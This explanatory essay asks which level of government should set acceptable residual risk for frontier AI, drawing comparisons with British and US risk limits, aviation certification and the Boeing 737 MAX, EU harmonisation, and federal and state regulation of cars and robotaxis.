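# Which level of government should set acceptable residual risk for AI deployment

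## What acceptable residual risk means and how levels of government share power over it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a maker or operator has applied all its safeguards. Aircraft, cars, medicines and industrial chemicals all carry some, and so do frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. No regulator can eliminate this risk without banning the product, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. In most industries a public authority decides, whether a state, a national government, the European Union or, more rarely, an international body. Who should decide for frontier AI is still in dispute.

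A risk tolerance is the highest residual risk that a decision-maker will accept, stated as the probability of a given harm per year, flight hour, lifetime or other unit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Suppose a company sells a portable gas heater for living rooms. A sensor shuts off the burner when oxygen runs low, but it sometimes fails, and carbon monoxide then kills about five of every million users each year. That rate is the residual risk. If a government accepts up to ten deaths per million users each year, that limit is its risk tolerance, and the heater passes.

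Suppose the government also requires a second sensor on any heater above three kilowatts. That rule resembles a capability threshold, which is a level of ability in an AI model, such as helping a novice build a weapon, that triggers further safeguards or a halt. Heat output is easy to measure and related to danger, but a limit in kilowatts does not set an acceptable number of deaths. An exemption for makers with small sales would be a coverage threshold. AI laws use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending to define which models or firms they cover, and these figures have no bearing on how much risk is acceptable.

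Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a proxy for risk that often omits external factors, such as who might want to misuse the model. Campos and colleagues explain that for any risk tolerance and level of capability, there is a minimum strength of safeguards that keeps the risk low enough, so fixing two of the three determines the third. A company that announces a capability threshold and a set of safeguards has therefore also chosen a risk tolerance, even if it has never calculated the number.

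### Five tasks that different bodies can hold

Besides choosing the limit, someone has to measure the heater against it, permit its release, enforce the rule once the heater is on sale, and compensate the families of the people it kills. One agency could do all of this, but governments often split up the work.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, supplies the risk figures for housing near chemical plants, and planning authorities grant or refuse permission to build. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the agency advises against most significant housing developments where a hypothetical resident would face a yearly risk of death above ten in a million. It raises no safety objection when the risk is below one in a million, and it examines cases in between more closely.

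The division of authority over American nuclear power is odder. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, traces it through Supreme Court decisions. The federal government regulates radiation safety. Yet in 1983 the Court let California block new plants until a state agency was satisfied that spent fuel could be disposed of, because the state's motive was economic. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear laboratory whose employee had been contaminated with plutonium.

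The laboratory in *Silkwood* had argued that such an award intrudes on federal safety regulation. The argument had some merit, because a company that expects to pay heavy damages has reason to be safer than the federal rule requires. In a later case the Court conceded that state lawsuits may have "some effect" on safety decisions, but let them proceed because the effect was not "direct and substantial". A body that controls compensation therefore has some influence over the limit. So does a body that chooses the test method, because a heater that passes a lenient test may fail a strict one.

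HSE distinguishes three approaches to choosing the limit. Equity-based rules start from everyone's right to a certain level of protection and usually set a fixed maximum level of risk. Utility-based rules weigh the cost of a safety measure against the harm it prevents. Technology-based rules require state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE criticizes each approach as a universal rule. Fixed limits can rest on unrealistic worst cases, cost-benefit comparisons put no upper bound on risk, and technology-based rules would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories. A benefit-risk test, which accepts a product if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, also sets no fixed upper limit on harm.

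HSE's own framework mixes the three. Above an upper line, a risk is unacceptable almost regardless of benefit. Below a lower line, the regulator usually asks for nothing more. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Politics partly determines where the lines fall. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. That figure comes from a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Their risks came before Parliament, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE accepts that another society might judge differently, which is probably the simplest argument for letting different governments set different limits.

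### What a limit means in numbers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expresses cancer risks from air pollution per lifetime. In EPA's *AirToxScreen Glossary of Terms*, a risk of one in a million means that for every million people who breathe a pollutant at a given level continuously for 70 years, one may develop cancer, on top of the cancers that other causes produce. The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Rounding down:

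340,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 340 cases per lifetime

340 ÷ 70 ≈ 5 cases per year

This would be the count if everyone in the country breathed the pollutant at the limit. The true number would probably be lower, because emissions from one factory reach far fewer people and EPA's risk estimates are upper bounds. But if a government applied the same limit separately to a hundred pollutants, and everyone breathed all of them at the limit, the total would be nearly 500 cases a year.

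The unit of a risk figure matters as much as the number. If people run the invented heater for 500 hours each winter, five deaths per million users per year is also one death per 100 million hours of use, or a one-in-10,000 chance of dying over 20 winters. These figures all describe the same risk, but a salesman would quote the hourly one and a plaintiff's lawyer the 20-winter one. In the glossary to *NATA*, an older air pollution assessment, EPA told readers to multiply an annual risk by 70 or divide a lifetime risk by 70 before comparing the two.

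The table applies that conversion to four limits. It assumes that all 340 million people face a risk exactly at the limit. For aviation, it also assumes that each person flies 50 hours a year and that nobody survives the failure.

| Limit as usually stated | One person's risk per year | One person's risk over 70 years | Cases per year among 340 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million per lifetime (cancer, EPA) | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1 million | 5 |
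| One in a billion per flight hour (catastrophic failure, US aviation) | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 286,000 | 17 |
| One in a million per year (death, HSE's "broadly acceptable" line) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,300 | 340 |
| One in 10,000 per year (death, HSE's upper limit for the public) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 143 | 34,000 |

HSE's one in a million is thus 70 times laxer than EPA's, even before allowing for the difference between a death and a case of cancer. For this traveller, the aviation figure falls between the two, although it looks a thousand times stricter than either. None of these rows is a forecast. HSE notes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better. In the late 1990s the actual risk of death from gas use in Great Britain was about one in 1.5 million per year, but HSE still stepped up enforcement because landlords who skipped cheap safety checks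 were putting tenants at risk.

Converting a risk figure to different units can also hide assumptions. Campos and colleagues restate one failure per billion flight hours as one per 114,155 plane-years, which is correct only if the plane flies all 8,760 hours of the year. For a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year, the rate is one per 333,000 plane-years.

It is not settled whether a limit on AI risk should apply to each model, to each developer or to all AI systems together. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now judge a model by the risk it adds relative to a baseline, often their own previous model or a competitor's. Because the baseline shifts as new models are released, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk grows.

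### Who has the last word in the United States

The heater described earlier causes five deaths per million users per year. Suppose one American state wants a limit of two and the federal government prefers ten. Without a federal rule, the state sets the limit within its borders, so shops there cannot sell the heater, but shops across the state line can.

Once Congress legislates, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause applies. It makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and the displacement of state law that follows from it is called preemption. Adkins and colleagues sort preemption by how Congress expresses its intent:

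- Express preemption rests on explicit wording in a federal statute or regulation.
- Field preemption needs no such wording. Courts infer it where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add anything, even rules that would complement the federal ones.
- Conflict preemption, which courts also infer, applies where a company cannot obey both laws at once or where the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

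If federal law occupied the field of heater safety, the state's limit would be preempted however sensible it was. A conflict argument would be harder to win. The maker can satisfy both governments by building a safer heater, so the case would probably depend on whether Congress meant ten as a minimum of protection or as a deliberate balance between safety and cheap heating.

A floor is a minimum level of protection that states may exceed but not weaken. The federal hazardous-waste statute sets one and expressly lets states impose "more stringent" requirements. Under a floor of ten, the strict state can still keep the heater out, and the federal government overrides only a state that would have allowed 20.

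A ceiling is a standard that states may neither exceed nor weaken. Under a ceiling of ten, the strict state has to allow the heater. Congress tends to set a ceiling by barring state rules that are not "identical" to the federal ones, or that are "in addition to, or different than" them. The second phrase comes from the meat inspection statute, and in 2012 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California slaughterhouse rules even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both the state and federal rules.

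William Buzbee, a law professor, thinks federal floors and ceilings differ in more than direction. His *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) calls a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" because it shuts out state regulators and can shut out state courts. If the federal agency chose badly, or its information is out of date, nobody else can correct it. Advocates of ceilings want this finality because it lets manufacturers plan. Whether one favors it depends largely on how often one expects the federal limit to be wrong.

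Congress can soften a ceiling with a savings clause, a provision that preserves specified state laws or lawsuits despite the federal statute. The Federal Boat Safety Act bars state safety regulations that differ from the federal ones, but it also provides that compliance does not relieve anyone of liability at common law. In 2002 the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause when it allowed injury claims to proceed. With a similar clause, the heater can still be sold in every state, and a victim's family can still ask a state jury to find it defective. But Adkins and colleagues stress that these cases depend on exact wording, and courts have sometimes found implied preemption despite a savings clause.

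A waiver is permission from a higher level of government for a lower level to apply its own stricter standard. The state proposes its limit of two, and a federal agency makes the final decision to approve or reject it. The best-known example is California's requests to set its own car emission standards under the Clean Air Act.

### The European Union and international bodies

Harmonisation is the EU's term for replacing divergent national rules with common ones. The treaty principle of subsidiarity limits it by requiring that the Union act only where member states cannot achieve an aim well enough on their own and the Union can do it better. Once the EU has legislated, whether a member state can set stricter rules depends on which treaty article the law rests on. Krämer and Onida point out in *Stricter Standards* that the treaty provisions on environmental measures allow more stringent national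 rules, so those measures set minimum standards. Where the treaties contain no such wording, stricter national law is in principle barred.

Laws for the internal market usually rest on Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, which generally prevents member states from applying stricter limits than the EU's, with narrow exceptions. Suppose the EU adopts the limit of ten for heaters, and one member state already has a limit of two. Under paragraph 4, that state may ask to keep its rule on grounds such as protecting health or the environment. It notifies the European Commission, which has six months to check for disguised trade barriers and approve or reject the rule. If the Commission does nothing, the rule stands. Member states still use this procedure. In January 2024, the EU's Official Journal published the European Commission's *Notification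 pursuant to Article 114, paragraph 4* (2024), authorising a stricter national measure.

A member state that had no limit before faces a much harder test under paragraph 5. It needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem that is specific to that country and arose after the EU law. Deaths in living rooms concern neither the environment nor the working environment, so the state could only bring the problem to the Commission, which must then consider proposing measures. When the Commission approves an exception, it must also immediately examine whether to adapt the EU rule, so one country's stricter limit can become the limit for the whole EU.

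International standards bind a country only if it adopts them. If a standards committee in Geneva published a limit of ten for heaters, a country that preferred two could ignore it. Trade law can add some pressure. For example, under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, members are supposed to base their food safety measures on international standards. But Victor explains in *Risk Management and the World Trading System* that countries still have wide latitude to choose their own level of protection if they support it with a scientific risk assessment and apply it consistently. The WTO agreement requires an importing country to accept another country's methods only if they achieve the importer's own "appropriate level" of protection.

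### The question for frontier AI

A developer can release a frontier model in California, Texas and France on the same day, and a catastrophe the model contributes to could spread beyond the place that approved the model. One state's limit may therefore affect what developers release everywhere if it is strict, or endanger people who had no vote on it if it is lax. Developers currently set most of the working thresholds, but three US states have passed laws, bills in Congress would displace state rules, and the EU has its own legislation. Which level of government should set the largest acceptable probability of a catastrophe, and should that number be a floor or a ceiling for the levels below it? Who should measure the risk, issue permits, enforce the rules and compensate victims?

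## Aviation and the one-in-a-billion standard

US and European regulators apply the same numerical limit to catastrophic failures in large passenger airplanes. A "catastrophic failure condition" is a failure or combination of failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean a probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. Ziosi and colleagues note that some risk frameworks for frontier AI adapt aviation's methods.

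The American rule is section 25.1309 in title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its current text comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. The rule defines an extremely improbable failure condition as one "not anticipated to occur" in the combined service lives of all airplanes of the same type. The one-in-a-billion figure does not appear in section 25.1309, where the only number is 1 in 1,000, a cap on certain hidden faults.

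The billionth appears in advisory circular 25.1309-1B, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which does not have the force of law. A manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides the material similarly. Its certification specifications for large airplanes, CS-25, use words, and the figures appear in the accompanying "acceptable means of compliance". Both agencies tie the permitted probability to the severity of the failure:

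| Failure condition | Typical effect | Word in the rule | Probability per flight hour in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10^-9 or less |

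### Where the number came from

The FAA traces the figure to British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They started from the accident record of the time, about one severe accident per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents. A new design, they reasoned, should do no worse:

1 accident per 1,000,000 hours = 10^-6 per flight hour

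10^-6 × 10% from system failures = 10^-7 per flight hour

10^-7 ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10^-9 per flight hour for each condition

Checking whether an airplane met the 10^-7 total required analyzing all of its systems together, which the British found onerous. They therefore assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* repeats this derivation and acknowledges that regulators assumed the figure of a hundred "arbitrarily".

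The one-in-a-billion figure is thus a hundredth of the 10^-7 per hour allowed for all the airplane's systems together. If nobody survives such a failure, someone who flies 50 hours a year at the full 10^-7 faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 200,000, which is five times HSE's "broadly acceptable" line.

The number can also conflict with the wording. Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 airplanes of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 450 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have more than a one-in-three chance of happening at least once, which is hard to reconcile with "not anticipated to occur". This problem did not arise with Concorde, because only 14 carried paying passengers.

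Airliners are much safer than the numerical limits require, and the FAA credits fail-safe design as well as the limits. Under fail-safe design, a single failure must never cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part. The FAA gives an example of a design that meets the one-in-a-billion limit but is still unacceptable. One part breaks with a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 per flight, and a hidden fault in another part is present 0.4% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 10^-9 per flight, but the hidden fault exceeds its own cap of 1 in 1,000.

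The FAA treats its figures as aids to engineering judgment and says they are not accident-rate goals. It will accept a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10^-9. It may reject a design that meets the number if experience suggests the failure can occur.

Keeping numbers in guidance makes them easier to revise. The manufacturers Bombardier and Garmin wanted even the verbal definitions moved out of the 2024 rule for the same reason, but the FAA refused. The ease of revision has mattered little so far, since the probability values are still those of the Concorde program.

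### How countries share the decision

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), leaves certification to national governments. Under Article 37, members work toward uniform rules and ICAO adopts international standards. Article 38 lets a country depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. Article 33 requires countries to recognize an airworthiness certificate issued by an aircraft's country of registration if that country's requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. A country can therefore set requirements below those standards, but its aircraft lose their guaranteed access to foreign airports.

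The one-in-a-billion limit spread because regulators copied it from one another. The FAA took it from British practice in 1982 and then aligned its guidance with that of the European authorities. ICAO did not set the limit, and when the FAA revised its rule, it found no corresponding ICAO standard.

ICAO sets a numerical limit on collision risk in shared airspace. Planners who want to put aircraft closer together on en-route airways must show that the risk stays below 5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension (vertical, lateral and lengthwise). It makes sense for an international body to set this limit, because a collision over the Atlantic can involve airplanes from two countries in airspace that a third controls. The figure is five times the limit for a single failure condition, but that doesn't make it five times laxer, because it covers all causes of collision in one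 dimension.

Article 33 deals with the certificates of individual aircraft. A new design needs a type certificate, and bilateral agreements set out how one country accepts a type certificate issued by another. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's home territory does most of the certification work. The other authority validates the result and concentrates on points where the two sets of standards differ. The FAA explains that a manufacturer that wants both approvals has to satisfy both standards at those points, unless one authority grants an exemption or accepts an equivalent. An airplane sold worldwide therefore usually has to meet the stricter rule.

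Manufacturers prefer a single rule. In 2022 the FAA proposed its own criteria for how system failures affect an airplane's structure. They were simpler than Europe's and in some cases more conservative. Almost every organization that commented on the wider package asked for closer alignment with EASA, and the FAA largely adopted the European text. It kept a few differences. For example, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable, but the FAA insisted on counting them.

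Matching standards across countries can also keep a country from adopting stricter ones. Canada's regulator argued that any failure condition that would kill someone should be classified as catastrophic. The FAA declined, partly because the change would have made its rules differ from Europe's. A failure that kills a few passengers is therefore allowed to be a hundred times as frequent as one that kills many.

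Agreement was also slow. An FAA advisory group finished drafting common criteria for hidden faults in May 2010. EASA adopted them in January 2020 and the FAA in August 2024.

### Why American states hear lawsuits but set no standards

American states have almost no say in aviation safety standards. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a California city's ban on jet takeoffs between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The ban affected only one regularly scheduled flight, but the five-to-four majority feared that the FAA could not manage the flow of air traffic if many cities passed similar bans. Although the case concerned noise, lower courts have since applied its reasoning to safety.

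In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), passengers sued after they were hurt in severe turbulence on a flight to Puerto Rico. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, held that federal law occupies the field of aviation safety. A jury could not apply local ideas of what a careful crew would do, but it could award damages under local law if the crew had fallen short of the federal standard, because Congress had preserved other legal remedies in a savings clause.

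The same court limited that ruling in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016). A pilot had died when his Cessna crashed in North Carolina in 2005, and his widow blamed the design of the engine's carburetor. The court rejected the engine maker's argument that FAA approval of the design ruled out a challenge under state law. Federal approval showed that the design met minimum standards, and state product liability law could require more unless it conflicted with federal law.

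The court relied partly on the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which Congress would have had little reason to pass if federal certification already protected manufacturers from design claims. The act is a statute of repose, which ends a manufacturer's liability after a fixed period whether or not anyone has been hurt yet. It bars most suits over small aircraft and their parts once they are 18 years old, but does not cover airliners in scheduled service.

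In the Third Circuit, a state legislature cannot set aircraft design requirements stricter than the federal standard, but a jury can hold a manufacturer liable for a design that meets it. For example, a state cannot require a second sensor in a cockpit, but its courts can make a manufacturer pay damages for leaving one out. Other appeals courts have divided federal and state authority differently, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

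### The Boeing 737 MAX

Reliance on a single sensor was central to one of aviation's worst regulatory failures in decades. Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

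The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Boeing based this classification on the assumption, allowed by FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. It had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controlled. It had not simulated the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

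The risk classification determined which limit applied. A major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing used "questionable math" to keep the classification below the level that would have required at least two sensors. In a later review, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue.

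By a rough calculation, MCAS may well have met the limit that Boeing assigned to it by classifying its failure as major rather than catastrophic. By March 2019 Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of these airplanes, most of them in the previous 15 months, and together they had flown perhaps a million hours. In that time a bad sensor had triggered MCAS on at least three flights, including the Indonesian airplane's previous flight, which landed safely. Three events per million hours is well within the limit of ten for a major failure condition, but 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

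Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff, argued in response that two crashes of a compliant airplane in under five months proved the regulatory system was broken.

The people who checked the classification mostly worked for Boeing. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also heard that Boeing engineers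 with delegated authority had faced undue pressure. It still thought delegation, which most aviation authorities practice, could be safe with adequate oversight.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the hazard after it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016. The NTSB reports that pilots repeated the evaluation in a simulator and left the hazard classification unchanged. HeraldNet, citing a Boeing presentation, says the company did not reevaluate the system before certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessments had not consistently kept up with the design, which is compatible with both accounts. It also faulted the rule for updated models, which let Boeing certify parts of the MAX to standards dating back to 1967. The rule required Boeing to assess each change and whatever that change affected, but did not require anyone to examine how all the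 changes interacted across the whole airplane.

The one-in-a-billion limit works well for parts that wear out or break at measurable rates, and it gives manufacturers and regulators in different countries a common way to compare designs. But in its 2024 guidance, the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Instead, specialists judge whether pilots will notice a failure and cope with it, and if they are satisfied, the analysis assumes that pilots will respond correctly. For complex software, which engineers cannot test exhaustively, the FAA relies on disciplined development processes.

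Regulators that use the same method can make the same mistakes. The FAA aligns its standards with those of other countries, so the NTSB warned that foreign airplanes might have the same weakness. It asked the FAA to alert regulators in Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Russia. EASA had validated the MAX in 2017.

### Who grounded the airplane, and what Congress changed

These countries had kept the power to act separately. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on March 11, 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on March 12, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for ordering a grounding. Canada acted on March 13. That left the United States as the last major user of the airplane, according to a *Washington Post* story that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cited in its preliminary findings. The FAA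 issued its own order later that day.

After the Indonesian crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS uncorrected. The agency told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The foreign groundings in 2019 are hard to reconcile with the duty to recognize other countries' certificates. The FAA had itself barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, and it kept the ban in place after European authorities had cleared their own fleets to fly. In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), a federal appeals court held that the FAA had violated Article 33. By that reasoning, a country that doubts another's certificate should have to show that the requirements behind it fall below ICAO's minimum. In 2019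 governments closed their airspace without first showing this, and how quickly they acted probably mattered more to passengers than their legal basis for acting.

Afterwards, other regulators accepted the FAA's decisions less automatically. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the joint review as a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation regulator. The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX in November 2020. EASA did its own review, added conditions and cleared the plane in January 2021. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

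Families of people who died on the Ethiopian flight sued Boeing in federal court in Chicago. In 2021 the company accepted liability for compensatory damages, even though the FAA had certified the plane.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and a company faces civil penalties if its managers interfere with these employees' work. The agency may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behavior. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. On Congress's instruction, the FAA revised its guidance in 2024 to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them.

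The act did not change the one-in-a-billion figure. A stricter figure would not have helped, because Boeing never had to apply the standard to an MCAS failure in normal flight.

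## Vehicles and the split between federal design rules and state road rules

American law puts no numerical limit on the deaths that motor vehicles may cause. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, or roughly one resident in 8,700. That is slightly above HSE's upper limit of one in 10,000 a year for the public, although drivers choose to accept part of the risk. Several bodies share responsibility for limiting these deaths. The federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, states regulate how people drive them, and juries can find manufacturers or drivers at fault.

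### Federal standards and the price of a life

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 directs the federal government to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, deaths and injuries. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in a Supreme Court brief that each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, therefore relies heavily on physical tests. In one of its crash tests, a car hits a barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, and the chest of an average-sized male dummy may compress by no more than 63 millimeters. A laboratory can measure that compression precisely, but the test does not measure how many people will die in the car.

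Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA buys some to check. The agency does not approve cars before they go on sale, whereas an airliner needs the FAA's approval first.

The agency's main power applies after a car is sold. If the car fails a standard, or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must notify the owner and fix it for free. A car that meets every standard can still have such a defect. The statute sets no failure rate that triggers a recall. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court required only a "significant number" of failures, and what counts as significant depends partly on how dangerous each failure is.

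NHTSA decides how strict to make a new standard largely by cost-benefit analysis. Its parent, the Department of Transportation, values the prevention of one expected death at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. In 2024 NHTSA required automatic emergency brakes on new cars and light trucks from 2029. It estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year and prevent 362 deaths a year:

$354 million ÷ 362 deaths ≈ $980,000 per death prevented

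The rule easily passed the cost-benefit test, even without counting the 24,000 injuries NHTSA expected the brakes to prevent or reduce. A device that cost $30 million per death prevented, and had no other benefit, would normally fail. The federal risk tolerance for cars is thus a limit on the cost of preventing a death, and the number of deaths it permits depends on what engineers can build cheaply. HSE's objection that cost-benefit rules put no upper bound on risk applies fully here.

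Congress can require a safety improvement even when it fails a cost-benefit test. In 2008, after a series of deaths in which drivers had backed over small children, often their own, Congress told NHTSA to improve drivers' view behind their cars. NHTSA found that the monetized costs of requiring rear cameras exceeded the monetized benefits, but adopted the requirement anyway.

### Identical standards, different verdicts

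Under the Safety Act, a state may regulate the "same aspect of performance" as a federal standard only if its own standard is identical (quoted in Duke University, 2021). A state that wanted stronger roofs than NHTSA requires could demand them for vehicles it buys for its own use, but not for its residents' cars.

The same section, the U.S. Code's *Sec. 30103*, contains a savings clause under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The Supreme Court has read this clause more narrowly than its wording, which on its own seems to let juries require any design.

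Alexis Geier was hurt while driving a 1987 Honda Accord that had no airbag. Federal rules required carmakers to put passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, in only some of their 1987 cars. Geier argued that Honda should have installed an airbag anyway. In *Geier et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc., et al* (2000), the Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four. The savings clause exempted lawsuits from the express ban on non-identical standards, but conflict preemption still applied. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, partly because it feared a public backlash against airbags. A jury verdict that every such car needed an airbag would have frustrated that plan.

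The federal plan also depended on the states. The department would have dropped the passive-restraint requirement if states with two-thirds of the population had passed strict enough seat belt laws. It was prepared to accept less protective cars if state laws made drivers safer.

After *Geier*, manufacturers argued that any choice in a federal standard protected them from lawsuits. Mazda made this argument after Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. The department had left the choice open mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts there were worth the cost.

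In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), the Court unanimously let the family sue. Justice Breyer, who had also written *Geier*, held that the department's judgment about cost-effectiveness did not by itself show that it wanted to forbid such suits, because otherwise almost every federal safety standard would also limit what juries could require. According to the National Law Journal's *High court allows state suits in seat belt cases*, Breyer also gave weight to the savings clause and to the government's own view that its regulation did not preempt the suit. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* read the decision as a limit on *Geier*.

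Under *Williamson*, a jury may decide that a reasonable manufacturer would have installed a safety device even if NHTSA calculated that it was too expensive for the lives it saves. A state legislature still may not contradict a federal standard that leaves the device out. The federal standard therefore binds state lawmakers but is usually only a minimum in court, and aircraft design is treated much the same way in the Third Circuit. Manufacturers get one set of design rules for all 50 states, but they cannot be sure that following those rules will protect them from liability.

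### When the software is the driver

States license drivers, write traffic laws, register cars and set insurance requirements. These powers greatly affect residual risk. In recent years, Mississippi's death rate per mile driven has been more than twice that of Massachusetts, although dealers in both states sell cars that meet the same federal standards.

The division works as long as the driver and the vehicle are separate. An automated driving system is vehicle equipment that does the driver's job, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" under several federal standards. A state could equally reason that the system, as a driver, needs the state's permission to use the roads.

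The Safety Act bans state rules that differ from a federal standard only where that standard is in effect for the same aspect of performance. No federal standard tests whether a car can drive competently, so for now states may set their own rules on this. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses paid rides. A company applying for a deployment permit must certify that it has tested the car under the conditions in which it will operate and show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages. California does not specify a maximum rate of crashes or deaths.

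California has used its power to stop a service. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two weeks after that, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles under federal law. As with the foreign groundings of the 737 MAX, a regulator other than the main design authority acted first.

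The federal recall power can also cover conduct that used to be a matter for traffic police. In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled software in about 3,000 vehicles because they had passed stopped school buses. When a person does this, a state court issues a fine that affects only that driver, whereas a software recall changes how the whole fleet drives in every state where it operates. This is a good reason for federal control of driving competence. But Waymo's cars broke a state traffic law, so a national driving standard would have to either incorporate 50 sets of such laws or replace parts of them.

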